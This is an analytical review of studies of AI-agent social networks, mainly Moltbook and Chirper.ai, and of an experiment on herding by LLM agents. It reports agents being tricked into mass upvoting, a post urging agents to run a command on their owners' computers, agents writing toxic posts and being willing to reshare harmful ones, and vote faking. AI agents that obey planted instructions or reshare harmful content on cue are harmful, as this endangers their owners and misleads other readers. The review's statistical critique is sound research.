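### Discussion size and the author's standing

De Marzo and colleagues asked whether upvotes keep pace with comments as discussions grow. They first removed posts that automated accounts had flooded. These posts were only 0.8% of the total but held about 10 million comments, roughly half of those collected. Ranking Moltbook's posts by raw comment count would therefore mainly measure how much spam they had attracted.

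In the remaining posts, the average number of upvotes $U$ grew with the number of comments $C$ roughly as

$$U \propto C^{0.79}.$$

A post with ten times as many comments as another therefore had about six times as many upvotes. On Reddit, where the exponent is close to 1, it would have about ten times as many. Large discussions on Moltbook receive less approval, relative to their size, than large discussions among people.

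De Marzo and colleagues found that none of the four explanations they tested accounted for the pattern. Downvotes made up a slightly smaller share of votes in large discussions than in small ones. A difference in timing did not explain the pattern, because votes and comments were both almost complete after a day, and the exponent stayed well below 1 among posts of the same age. The author's standing and arguments in the comments did not explain it either. Repeated comments may contribute, since one agent can comment many times but should be able to vote only once. In 39.5% of the threads that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied, a single agent other than the thread's author wrote more than half the comments.

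In their test of arguments, De Marzo and colleagues found that posts with more disagreement in the comments did not receive fewer upvotes, once they allowed for the size of the discussion. If agents withheld approval from posts that others criticised, those posts should have received fewer. However, the study measured disagreement using lists of words, so it cannot separate a sound correction from a quarrel over taste.

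Upvotes had a higher rank correlation, a measure that keeps a few very large values from dominating, with the author's karma (0.48) than with the number of comments (0.32). This may be because agents vote for well-known authors. However, karma consists of votes, so a popular post raises its author's karma, and upvotes and karma would be correlated even if agents ignored authors' names. Follower counts are less affected by this problem, and their correlation with upvotes was almost as high, at 0.46.

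*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) goes further and treats karma as a sign of trust, because it correlated with follower count at 0.43. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.001. A few unusual accounts could produce this difference. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, the five accounts with the most karma held about 17% of the total despite averaging only ten posts each, and the researchers conclude that these accounts did not earn their karma by taking part.

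Even the higher figure is weak evidence of trust. An agent with a checklist like the one above follows accounts it has upvoted several times (step 5). That step alone may explain the link between karma and followers, whether or not the agent has any reason to consider the accounts reliable.

### Requested, automated and faked votes

The poster of "Agentic Karma farming" on Moltbook predicted that the post would get many upvotes and reach first place in m/general. The poster also apologised for tricking agents into upvoting and told those that had done so that they had taken part in an experiment. The post reached the top of the site's ranking, and Spinner and Illingworth recorded 26,729 upvotes, 124 downvotes and 1,955 comments.

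They explain that agents tend to engage with confident, direct claims, and so made the prediction come true. This may be right, since language models often do what a text implies they should. But nobody posted the same text without the prediction for comparison. The vote total is also doubtful, because votes on Moltbook were easy to fake in its first days.

The clearest example, from Scott Alexander's *Moltbook* on Astral Codex Ten, is an account called Shellraiser that declared itself king and received 316,416 upvotes, more than the number of agents on the site at the time. Alexander concludes that its owner had found a way to inflate the count, probably to promote a cryptocurrency of the same name. Spinner and Illingworth also found Moltbook posts describing flaws in the site's voting system.

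Inflated totals affect the research on inequality. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) studied the first twelve days using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one account has everything. The coefficient was 0.601 for posts written per account and 0.992 for upvotes received. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of the upvotes. This concentration could be the result of a cascade, in which agents vote for whatever others have already voted for.

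But one post in Price and colleagues' data had 886,840 upvotes, although only 15,083 accounts had posted or commented in the whole period. They left out another sixteen posts, whose authors the site no longer identified, which had about 2 million upvotes between them. Zerhoudi and colleagues' data cover a longer period, but the highest total in them is 7,858. Either Moltbook had corrected the inflated counts before Zerhoudi and colleagues collected their data, or their collection missed those posts.

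Votes were still very unequal after Price and colleagues removed the top 1% of accounts, with a coefficient of 0.786. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, the coefficient was above 0.9 for both the upvotes that agents received and their karma. Inequality alone doesn't show that agents judged badly. A few accounts might have written most of the good posts, and a site where over half of posts get no votes will have a high coefficient anyway.

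The first quarter of accounts to post received an average of 1,692 upvotes each, and the last quarter 1.9. Faked votes inflate these averages, but the medians were also far apart, at 21 and 1. Price and colleagues note that early accounts had more time and less competition, and may have had more skilled owners. The extra time probably helped by letting them write more posts, since De Marzo and colleagues found that a post gets nearly all its upvotes within a day. The gap is consistent with agents following popular accounts, but the early accounts' other advantages could also explain it.

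An agent can upvote a post without approving of it. Spinner and Illingworth's agent summarised what others were discussing and automatically upvoted every post it cited, including any it cited as an example of aggressive advertising. They disclosed this at the foot of each summary, but Moltbook counts these votes in its totals the same way as votes from agents that liked the post.

Owners could also manufacture comments. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in his data (131,399 of 405,707), nearly all on 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests that one person ran all four. The accounts mostly chose new posts with few votes, where an early comment is easy to see. Their share of all comments on the site may have been much lower, because Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 2.2 million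 comments on a single day between 4 and 6 February, more than five times as many as Li had for his whole period.

The flood also coincided with the switch to a 30-minute heartbeat, so a comparison of comments before and after 5 February measures the combined effect of both.

Agents noticed some of the abuse. Alexander describes a few that complained about spam, but their replies were vague and had no effect. One prominent agent campaigned against others that upvoted automatically. However, the posts Alexander saw had only one or two upvotes each, and he suspected the agent had misread the totals or made them up.

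### How autonomous the agents were

These cases raise the question of how many of the site's posts, comments and votes came from agents. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents registered in early February, an average of 88 each. The site could not check whether an account belonged to an agent, and a person with an account's key could post directly. Zerhoudi and colleagues nevertheless rule out large groups of agents under one owner, because only eight of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents were linked to more than one agent. But one person can have several X accounts, and 71% of these accounts had neither a profile picture nor a description, so one owner could have created many of them.

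Li tried to detect human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while prompts from a person should make the intervals less even. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human steering. Of 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, 27% fell in the first group, 37% in the second and the rest in between. Li then traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness and an invented religion based on crustaceans. Three began with accounts that posted irregularly, and none began with an account that posted regularly.

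Accounts can post irregularly without a person being involved. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the hundred most active accounts still running in March and found 99 of them irregular. In the busiest account, half of the actions came within 0.012 seconds of the previous one, too fast for any person. These accounts worked in rapid bursts with long pauses, as scripts often do.

Li's best supporting evidence comes from a security failure that took the site offline for about 44 hours. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 88% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards were irregular, compared with 37% overall. But the shutdown could make a regular account look irregular. Suppose an agent's posts are separated by five gaps of four hours and one of 44. The average gap is 10.7 hours and the standard deviation is 14.9, a ratio of 1.4, which is well inside the range that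 Li attributes to people. If Li's calculation includes the shutdown, the 88% partly reflects the shutdown rather than human involvement.

*When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and habits of engagement, and how some people also got round the site's checks to run spam campaigns. De Marzo and colleagues argue that there was too much activity for people to have directed each interaction. Both can be true, because an owner who writes "upvote generously" into a file influences every later vote without choosing any of them. The agent still decides which posts to upvote, but its owner has largely decided how often it will do so.

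Nobody outside the company can currently tell these cases apart for votes. Li could study posts and comments because each has an author and a time. Price and colleagues note that Moltbook's public data give only the total number of votes on an item, not who cast them. A total of 40 could come from 40 agents that read a post and liked it, 40 agents that followed a checklist, or one owner using 40 accounts.

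## Chirper.ai and Moltbook: whether agents reward hostile, negative or persuasive posts

Chirper.ai is a social network like X where every user is an agent. Each agent has a backstory, a prompt that describes its personality, and a memory of its past posts and actions. The site's software regularly prompts each agent to choose from a list of actions, such as posting, replying, liking or disliking a post, following another agent or looking up what is trending. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) covers about 32,000 agents that wrote 7 million English posts between April 2023 and May 2024.

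The study measured hostility with Perspective, a Google program that scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1, and counted a post as toxic if it scored above 0.5. By this measure, 9,813 agents, or 31%, wrote at least one toxic post. Toxic posts contained more anger and disgust than posts in general, and humans were one of their main subjects.

These figures describe what agents wrote. A filter run by agents favours hostility only if hostile posts get more engagement than others. Hashemi and Macy measured each post's engagement as the sum of its likes, comments and views. Agents with at least one toxic post had higher average scores than agents with none, by 0.2 standard deviations. But the more an agent posts, the more likely it is to have written something toxic. If one post in 200 is toxic, an agent has a 5% chance of having written a toxic post after 10 posts and a 92% chance after 500. Agents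 that post more probably also have more followers, so their higher engagement may have nothing to do with toxicity.

Comparing each agent's toxic posts with its own other posts controls for differences between agents. Of the 9,813 agents, 80% got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts, while the other 20% got far more on their toxic ones. Hashemi and Macy conclude that toxicity does not usually raise engagement, but that the 20% could act as "super-spreaders".

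Chance could produce much the same split. Suppose an agent has ten posts, nine scoring 5 and one scoring 55, and one of the ten, chosen at random, is toxic. Nine times out of ten the toxic post scores 5, while the others average about 11. One time in ten it scores 55 and the others average 5. Most such agents would appear to do somewhat better without toxicity and a few would appear to do far better with it, even if toxicity had no effect on scores. This explanation fits agents with only one or two toxic posts better than those with many.

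The split also doesn't show which kind of post got more engagement overall. If 80 agents each lose 1 point on their toxic posts and 20 agents each gain 10, toxic posts have a net gain of 120 points. A ranking would respond to those gains even though most agents lost points by being toxic. The scores also count views, which record only that the site showed someone the post, so a toxic post that the site displayed widely would score well without any likes or comments.

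Hashemi and Macy also traced two hashtags. #AIRights reached 1,833 agents, while #KillAllHumans reached only 91. The first agent to use #AIRights had 71 followers and the first to use #KillAllHumans had 9, so the difference in reach may be due to these follower counts rather than to agents' reluctance to pass on the more hostile hashtag.

The researchers then took 500 agents that had posted toxic material and asked half of them whether they would share one of those posts again. The other half first had to consider what harm the post might do, and were 43% less willing to share it. The agents only stated an intention, and nobody checked what they posted afterwards. Still, the result suggests that an agent may share a post it would have judged harmful if someone had asked.

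### Negative posts and their replies

There is more direct evidence from Moltbook that agents react to negativity. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) analysed 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments from 27 January to 6 May 2026. A program labelled the texts as negative, neutral or positive, and its labels matched human ones for 84% of a test set of 300.

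Negative posts received an average of 1.54 comments, compared with 0.43 for neutral posts and 0.38 for positive ones. Negative posts made up 8% of all posts but received 24% of comments.

But Ben chaabane and colleagues did not control for other differences between the posts. Many neutral posts were probably strings of code for claiming cryptocurrency. If these made up 41% of all posts, as they did in the first forty days, and drew no comments, the remaining neutral posts would have averaged about 0.88 comments. Negative posts would then have averaged about 1.8 times as many comments as those neutral posts, instead of 3.6 times as many.

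The strings would not explain why negative posts lead positive ones by about four to one, but length might. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that posts with some engagement averaged 147 words, while ignored posts averaged 34. Greetings are usually positive and short, while complaints and warnings need some explanation. Comparing negative and positive posts of the same length would show how much of the difference is due to tone.

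Missing comments may also have affected the ratio of 3.6, because the posts and comments came from a public archive that doesn't hold every comment. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) found that an earlier copy of the archive had comments for only about 60% of the posts that had received any, mostly because the comments covered a shorter period than the posts. Posts from outside that period would appear to have no replies. If the later copy had the same gap, and negative posts were more common in the period it covered well, the ratio is too high.

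Ben chaabane and colleagues then looked at the tone of the replies. The table shows the percentage of replies in each tone, by the tone of the post or comment they answered.

| Tone of the item answered | Negative replies | Neutral replies | Positive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |
| Neutral | 17.4% | 55.6% | 27.0% |
| Positive | 11.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| All comments | 19.6% | 53.8% | 26.6% |

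Negative posts on Moltbook made the conversation more negative. They received about ten percentage points more negative replies than usual and ten points fewer positive ones, although negative replies remained a minority. The study concludes that agents neutralise negativity, because most replies to negative posts were neutral. But most comments on Moltbook were neutral anyway, and negative posts received no more neutral replies than usual.

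The most active agents contributed to this. Without the top 10%, the share of negative replies to negative items fell from 29.7% to 23.5%. Ben Chaabane and colleagues also found a link between negative posts and negative comments on the same day, but no sign that negative posts led to more negative comments the next day.

Two other studies found the same tendency for open hostility. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label conflict, meaning antagonism aimed at another agent. When a post contained conflict, 13.7% of its comments did too, compared with 3.6% under other posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 29.8% of toxic comments answered a toxic post. That is roughly ten times what random matching would produce, since only about 3% of all the posts and comments they labelled were toxic. They nevertheless treat the figure as low and infer that the hostility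 came mostly from the commenters. The posts' subjects may explain some of this tendency, since even a calm post about a quarrel can attract hostile comments.

Feng and colleagues also found that most hostile comments received no reply, and suggest that agents avoid conflict. The lack of replies is weak evidence for this because few comments of any kind received replies on Moltbook.

### Why neutral replies still matter

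A neutral reply may help spread a negative post even if it doesn't pass on the anger. If a ranking counted only replies, the average negative post would score 3.6 times as high as the average neutral one. It would still score about 3 times as high if the ranking left out every negative reply, assuming that replies to posts have the same mix of tones as replies in general.

X's formula works this way, since any predicted reply raises a post's score. On Moltbook, votes determine the score, but Ben chaabane and colleagues counted only comments, so their result shows what agents would promote if the site ranked posts by replies, not what they did promote.

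Posts that drew many comments did not always draw upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents with negative karma, meaning more downvotes than upvotes, averaged 63 comments on their posts, compared with a site average of about five. They describe these accounts as provocative and attribute the comments to automated responders. One post would have ranked near the top by comments, with 99,463 by the site's own count, but it had only two upvotes.

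Feng and colleagues cite a study by Manik and Wang, who found that Moltbook posts containing instructions for agents were more likely than other posts to draw replies cautioning against unsafe behaviour. If posts were ranked by replies, these warnings would help the instructions rise, just as any other replies would.

### Propaganda

Jose and colleagues asked whether agents reward persuasion. They counted a post as propaganda if it used techniques such as slogans, name-calling or appeals to fear in a deliberate attempt to shape attitudes or behaviour. They used GPT-4o-mini to classify 673,127 posts by this definition. Two experts also labelled a sample, and the model's labels matched theirs about as well as the two experts' labels matched each other.

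Propaganda made up 6.3% of posts, and political propaganda 1%. Ten agents wrote 24% of the political propaganda. These figures measure how much propaganda agents produced, and a few determined owners could raise them even if every reader ignored the posts.

Jose and colleagues measured engagement by counting comments, and found an average of 7.8 on propaganda posts and 7.0 on others. They included only posts with at least one comment, which left out more than two thirds of the total. This excludes most of the cryptocurrency strings, but also any ordinary post that agents ignored. Readers can use the published counts to compare engagement across all posts as well.

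| Posts included | Comments per propaganda post | Comments per other post | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only posts with comments | 7.8 | 7.0 | 1.1 |
| All posts | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| All posts except an assumed 41% that were cryptocurrency strings | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

In the second row, posts whose comments are missing from the archive count as having none. The third row is based on the assumptions that the strings were as common as in the first forty days, that none of them counted as propaganda and that nobody commented on them. Under these assumptions, propaganda posts got fewer comments than ordinary posts. The result therefore depends on the treatment of spam, and the evidence that agents favour propaganda is weak.

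Any real difference might also come from who wrote the posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that an author's karma was a better predictor of whether a post got a reaction than the post's length or any other feature they tested. When a few accounts write much of the propaganda, their karma can raise or lower the average for the whole category.

Under political propaganda, 69% of comments were neither political nor propaganda, and 6.6% were political propaganda, compared with 2.1% under ordinary posts. Jose and colleagues therefore see little evidence that comments amplify propaganda. This is right if amplifying means repeating the message, but comments that don't repeat it would still have raised the posts in a ranking by replies. The labels also don't record whether a comment agreed with the post. A comment like "Great point, thanks for sharing" would count as neither political nor propaganda,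 even though it supports the post.

### Toxic posts and votes

*Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to assign each of 44,376 posts from Moltbook's first five days to one of five levels. The model's labels matched human labels for about 92% of a test sample.

| Level | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Safe | 73.0% |
| Edgy (irony or mild provocation) | 8.4% |
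| Toxic (insults, harassment) | 10.4% |
| Manipulative (such as fear appeals or demands for obedience) | 6.7% |
| Malicious (such as scams or attempts to steal passwords) | 1.4% |

About 93% of posts on technology were at the safe level, compared with only 40% of those on politics. In the worst hour, two thirds of all new posts fell outside the safe level. These figures do not by themselves show that agents encouraged harmful posts, because a single account can change them by posting more. One agent wrote 4,535 nearly identical posts, about a tenth of the dataset.

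Jiang and colleagues' evidence about what agents reward comes from the ten most upvoted and ten most downvoted posts. In most of the upvoted posts, agents proclaim themselves king or advertise cryptocurrencies. Seven posts appear on both lists, which Jiang and colleagues take to mean that the most visible posts were also the most divisive.

The vote totals don't support this. Downvotes were 0.1% to 0.8% of the votes on those seven posts, compared with a Moltbook average of 0.6% over the first forty days. At that average rate, a post with 100,000 votes gets about 600 downvotes, so it can be on both lists without being divisive. Many of the upvotes were probably also fake, because owners could easily inflate the counts then. The lists are therefore poor evidence of what agents liked.

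Two of the other three heavily downvoted posts are more informative. One invited agents to run a command on their owners' computers and received 100 downvotes. The other came from someone claiming to be a human who had hacked into the site. Jiang and colleagues report that both drew mostly negative reactions. Agents may have recognised and rejected some plainly unsafe requests, but two posts are too few to establish a pattern.

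Zerhoudi and colleagues extended the toxicity labels to 2.5 million posts and comments. The ten authors with the largest number of harmful items received 80,291 upvotes in total. The published percentages imply that these ten wrote about 276,000 posts and comments, so they averaged about 0.29 upvotes per item, compared with about 0.92 across everything labelled.

So these authors earned their totals by writing a lot, and received less than a third of the usual upvotes per contribution. This may not mean that voters disliked them, because comments on the site averaged only 0.13 upvotes and an author who mainly commented would have a low rate anyway. We would need separate figures for posts and comments to tell whether toxicity raised or lowered their votes.

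### Whether upvotes change what agents write

Even if agents did reward a certain kind of post, the site's content would change only if authors responded to the reward. Feng and colleagues tested whether they did, using the records of 148,000 Moltbook agents from 27 January to 28 February. For each agent with at least one upvoted post, they examined what the agent did after its post with the most votes.

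Their first measure is the share of an agent's posts that came after its most upvoted one:

$$r = \frac{\text{posts after the most upvoted post}}{\text{all posts by the agent}}$$

Feng and colleagues interpret a value above 0.5 as a sign that the reward made the agent post more. When they sorted the agents by karma, the moving average fell from about 60% among agents with the most karma to about 35% among those with a karma of 5. They conclude that agents, especially popular ones, respond strongly to upvotes.

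Yet $r$ would rise with karma even if votes had no effect. Suppose that an agent writes $n$ posts and that each is equally likely to get the most votes. On average, half of the other posts come after it, so the expected value is

$$\frac{n-1}{2n}.$$

This is 25% for an agent with two posts, 33% with three, 45% with ten and almost 50% with a hundred. Agents with little karma have usually posted little, so 35% is about what we would expect for them. The number of posts alone could explain most of the slope.

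Growing activity is a likely cause of the values above 50% among the most popular agents. The faster heartbeat introduced on 5 February gave agents eight times as many occasions to post. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 cryptocurrency strings, 96% of that day's posts. An agent whose best post came in the first week would have written many more posts afterwards, regardless of how many votes that post received. Early posts were also more likely to be an agent's best because they had less competition and more faked votes.

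The agents may not have known about their upvotes. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the site's checklist for agents did not include checking their own posts for replies until about 1 March, after Feng and colleagues' data end. Some agents may have looked anyway. An owner who saw a post do well could also have set the agent to post more, in which case a person caused the effect.

Feng and colleagues also measured how closely agents' posts matched their personas, the descriptions in their profiles. A program converts the description and each post into lists of numbers and compares them, giving higher values for closer meanings. Among 9,214 agents with a persona and at least three posts, average similarity fell from 0.345 before an agent's most upvoted post to 0.256 after it. It fell for 71% of the agents, and more often for those with the highest vote counts. The researchers argue that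 rewards draw agents away from their stated identities.

Feng and colleagues did not compare these agents with agents of the same age that had received few votes, and their own data suggest that the similarity would have fallen anyway. They followed agents that were active for at least a week and averaged the similarity of everything each had written so far. This average, which was not measured around any upvoted post, fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh. Because it still included writing from the earlier days, new posts and comments must have drifted further than the average suggests.

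Hashemi and Macy saw similar drift on Chirper.ai, where agents' posts moved away from their backstories over the months. Agents that followed each other also became more alike, even those that never had a backstory. Hashemi and Macy attribute the drift to social influence. Agents could also have become more alike by discussing the same trending subjects, but neither explanation requires a reward.

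An agent's first posts may explain part of the early fall in similarity. Jiang and colleagues note that many agents began by introducing themselves, and an introduction naturally resembles the profile. The cryptocurrency strings, which made up 57% of all posts in Feng and colleagues' data, may explain another part, because a line of code doesn't resemble any persona. For example, if ordinary posts keep a similarity of 0.345 and strings score 0.1, the average for an agent's later posts falls to 0.256 when strings make up 36% of them.

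By one measure, agents also hardly wrote about their stated interests in the first place. Feng and colleagues matched personas with randomly chosen posts and comments to see how much they would resemble each other by chance, and set a threshold that only 5% of these pairs exceeded. Just 5.8% of agents' actual posts exceeded it.

*The Moltbook Files* (2026) describes a loop in which agreeable posts rise in the rankings and attract upvotes, while agents drift from their personas towards seeking approval. This is plausible for models trained to be agreeable. But a fall in similarity between an agent's posts and its persona does not show that the later posts were more agreeable, more sensational or closer to what had earned votes. An agent that moved from its persona to posting code would show the same fall.

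Ben chaabane and colleagues cite *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) for evidence that Moltbook agents interact without lasting influence or shared memory. If so, the agents would have difficulty learning from votes. An experiment like the one Muchnik and colleagues ran on human comments could settle whether they do learn from them. Researchers would give extra upvotes to randomly chosen posts and compare what the agents who posted them wrote next with what other agents wrote.

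### Complaints about spam

Agents also expressed disapproval of the flood of cryptocurrency strings. Feng and colleagues searched communities unrelated to cryptocurrency for posts discussing the strings and found 886, of which 305 were complaints. In one, an agent objected that every other post was spam and that there were "zero actual conversations". Complaints also appeared in communities that had received no strings. Feng and colleagues conclude that agents actively enforce shared norms.

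Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence that agents enforce norms, a conclusion based largely on how rarely agents downvoted. The two findings are compatible, because an agent can write a complaint without downvoting.

The complaints were also few. The dataset contains about 597,000 spam strings, nearly 2,000 for every complaint. Because the complaints were separate posts, they did not lower the spam's rank in the feed. If agents had complained in replies to the spam, a ranking by replies would have moved it up. Enforcement requires some consequence for the offender, which on Moltbook would have had to come from downvotes or a moderator.

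### Whether the rewarded posts were true

Hashemi and Macy, Ben chaabane and colleagues, Jose and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues measured tone, persuasion, toxicity or resemblance to a persona. None checked whether the posts that drew more reactions were true. Their labels can't replace such a check, because even propaganda may use true facts selectively.

The nearest evidence comes from *The Moltbook Files*, which reports that training a language model on Moltbook posts lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. This suggests that the site's text is a poor source for learning facts, but it does not show that votes favoured the worst posts. Showing that would require comparing a model trained on highly upvoted posts with one trained on posts that agents ignored.

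## Song recommendations: whether agents follow popularity counts

A Moltbook post may have many votes because agents liked it, or because they saw that others had voted for it. The reason can't be determined from the site's records, because each post has only one history. An experimenter can repeat the same setup several times. If an item does well in every run, the audience probably likes it, but if it wins in one run and does poorly in another, early luck decided the outcome.

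In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors, mostly young Americans, on their website, Music Lab. Visitors picked a song by its title and the band's name, listened to it, rated it and could then download it.

The researchers ran two experiments, each with nine separate copies of the site, or "worlds". In the independent world, about 1,400 people saw no download counts. In each of the other eight, about 700 people saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All counts began at zero. The first experiment showed the songs in a grid in random order, and the second listed them with the most downloaded at the top.

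In the worlds with counts, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs, and the most popular songs differed from world to world. Both effects were larger in the second experiment. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent world. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely failed and the worst rarely became hits, but the songs in between could finish at almost any rank.

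People were herding, which means choosing an item because others chose it, against their own judgement. Herding becomes a cascade when each choice raises the count that the next person sees, which compounds the error.

The second experiment also moved popular songs to the top of a list, where people are more likely to look. According to *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021), Hogg and Lerman later separated the effects of position and social influence and found that position mattered twice as much. The first experiment therefore better shows how far people follow the counts themselves.

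### The same experiment with agents

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) reports a version of Music Lab for agents. The team includes Hashemi and Macy, who also studied Chirper.ai. The team tested 13 models and created 12,960 agents with each, 168,480 in all. They used a music generator to write 48 new songs, so that no model could have learned from its training data which ones were popular. The agents received only the titles and lyrics.

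Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite genres. It saw all 48 titles and had to pick four. It then read the lyrics of those four and answered yes or no to recommending each one. Every yes raised that song's count by one before the next agent's turn.

Each model had 17 worlds:

| Worlds | Agents in each | Counts shown | Order of titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,440 | No | Random |
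| 8 | 720 | Yes | Random |
| 8 | 720 | Yes | Most recommended first |

Agents with sorted lists were also told how the list was sorted. Agents who saw counts saw them both when picking titles and when judging lyrics, so the results can't show whether a high count mainly got a song read or also made agents like it better after reading it. Either effect is enough to start a cascade, since a song that no agent picks can't receive a recommendation.

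Agents have some reason to follow the counts in this task, because a title reveals little about a song, while the count reflects the judgments of agents that had read the lyrics. But some of those agents read the lyrics only because the song's count was already high, so the count overstates how many found it independently.

### Measuring the effect

Hashemi and colleagues used two main measures. Both start from a song's share of all recommendations in a world. Let $p_w(i)$ be the share of song $i$ in world $w$, and $p_0(i)$ its share in the independent world. Divergence measures how far a world with counts moved from independent judgement:

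$$D_w = \sum_i p_w(i)\,\log\frac{p_w(i)}{p_0(i)}$$

It is zero if the shares are identical. (The researchers first added half a recommendation to every song's total, because a song with no recommendations in the independent world would make the result infinite.)

Unpredictability measures how much the worlds differ from each other. For each song, it takes the difference in share between every pair of worlds and averages these differences, then averages the result over all $K$ songs. With $W$ worlds,

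$$U = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\;\binom{W}{2}^{-1}\sum_{j<k}\left|p_j(i)-p_k(i)\right|.$$

Suppose there are only two songs and two worlds with counts.

| | Song A | Song B | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent world | 60% | 40% | |
| World 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.23 |
| World 2 | 20% | 80% | 0.33 |

The average divergence is 0.28. Each song's share differs by 70 percentage points between the two worlds, so unpredictability is 0.70. If both worlds had instead ended at 90% and 10%, the average divergence would have fallen only slightly, to 0.23, but unpredictability would have been zero. The counts would then have exaggerated a preference that agents already had, in the same way in both worlds, so a high divergence alone does not show that the wrong song won.

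### Results

All 13 models diverged from their independent judgement when they saw popularity counts. The average divergence was about nine times the human figure when the counts were unsorted and four times when they were sorted. Sorting increased divergence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Song shares also became less predictable. With sorted counts, a song's share differed between two worlds by an average of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points between random halves of the independent world. With 48 songs, the average share is 2.1%, so the average difference between two worlds was larger than the average song's share.

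Recommendations also became more concentrated. The Gini coefficient averaged 0.45 without counts, 0.71 with unsorted counts and 0.79 with sorted ones.

To see how much depended on the earliest choices, Hashemi and colleagues correlated each song's share among the first 30 agents in each world with its share among all later agents. The table shows these correlations alongside the correlation between a song's share in worlds with counts and its share in the independent world.

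| Population | With independent shares, unsorted | With independent shares, sorted | First 30 with later agents, unsorted | First 30 with later agents, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.740 | 0.557 | 0.316 | 0.723 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.738 | 0.689 | 0.878 | 0.882 |
| Other models, average | 0.487 | 0.336 | 0.866 | 0.932 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.815 | 0.823 | 0.889 |
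| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.118 | 0.792 | 0.998 |

In all 13 models, when agents saw songs sorted by popularity count, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later success better than independent judgement did. In Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, later agents reproduced the early ranking almost exactly, and that ranking was only weakly related to what the model recommended when it saw no counts.

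The human figures for the first 30 visitors are harder to compare. Visitors to the first Music Lab experiment downloaded about 1.2 songs each, so the first 30 made around 36 downloads among 48 songs. So few downloads would predict later success poorly even if everyone had followed the counts. By comparison, 30 agents that each judged four songs could make as many as 120 recommendations.

The five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, herded less than the other eight models. With sorted counts, the other eight diverged 3.2 times as far as the reasoning models and were nearly twice as unpredictable. Three reasoning models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly more predictable than people in that condition.

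Models with higher scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability, also diverged less. The rank correlation was −0.85 with sorted counts and −0.55 with unsorted ones. The study included only 13 models, and most of the high scorers were also reasoning models, so it doesn't show whether ability, reasoning or some other part of their training reduced herding.

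Making the non-reasoning models' choices less random did not reduce herding. Letting agents pick 12 songs instead of four cut average divergence from 1.19 to 0.75, but unpredictability fell only slightly. Agents that read more of what is available therefore depend less on others' choices, but they still depend on them heavily.

### Whether cascades correct themselves

A platform could tolerate some herding if later readers corrected the early mistakes. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, works out when they will. Suppose that people choosing alone would mostly prefer B to A, but A has taken an early lead. A can keep its lead only if the next person chooses it with a probability at least as high as its share of past choices:

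$$P(\text{next chooses } A) \;\ge\; \text{share of past choices for } A$$

In van de Rijt's example, only 15% of people would choose A over B on their own, but by chance 95% of the first group choose A. If the next group gives equal weight to its own taste and to the crowd, 55% choose A, halfway between 15% and 95%. If the two groups are the same size, A's total share falls to 75%. Each later group sees weaker support for A and chooses it less often, until B overtakes it. A would stay ahead only if the crowd's influence were strong enough to reproduce A's majority in full.

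Van de Rijt found that social influence was too weak to sustain a false majority in six earlier experiments on people. The best known is Solomon Asch's from the 1950s, in which people had to say which of three lines matched another in length. When everyone else in the room gave the same wrong answer, 37% of people went along with it. A false majority that persuades only 37% of newcomers will soon stop being a majority. When one other person gave the right answer, the figure fell to 9%. Van de Rijt also ran a new experiment with longer sequences of choices, and the better option finished ahead in every trial.

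Music Lab shows the same tendency, even with falsified download counts. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts inverted the songs' popularity, so that the least downloaded appeared to be the most downloaded, and let 12,207 people continue from there. For most songs, the false popularity became real, but the most appealing songs eventually recovered.

Hashemi and colleagues applied a test that van de Rijt had used on the Music Lab data. They split each world's choices into earlier and later halves and measured how well each half's ranking matched the independent ranking. Among people, the later half matched better in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 with unsorted counts and from 0.58 to 0.66 with sorted counts. Among agents, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change with sorted counts was close to zero.

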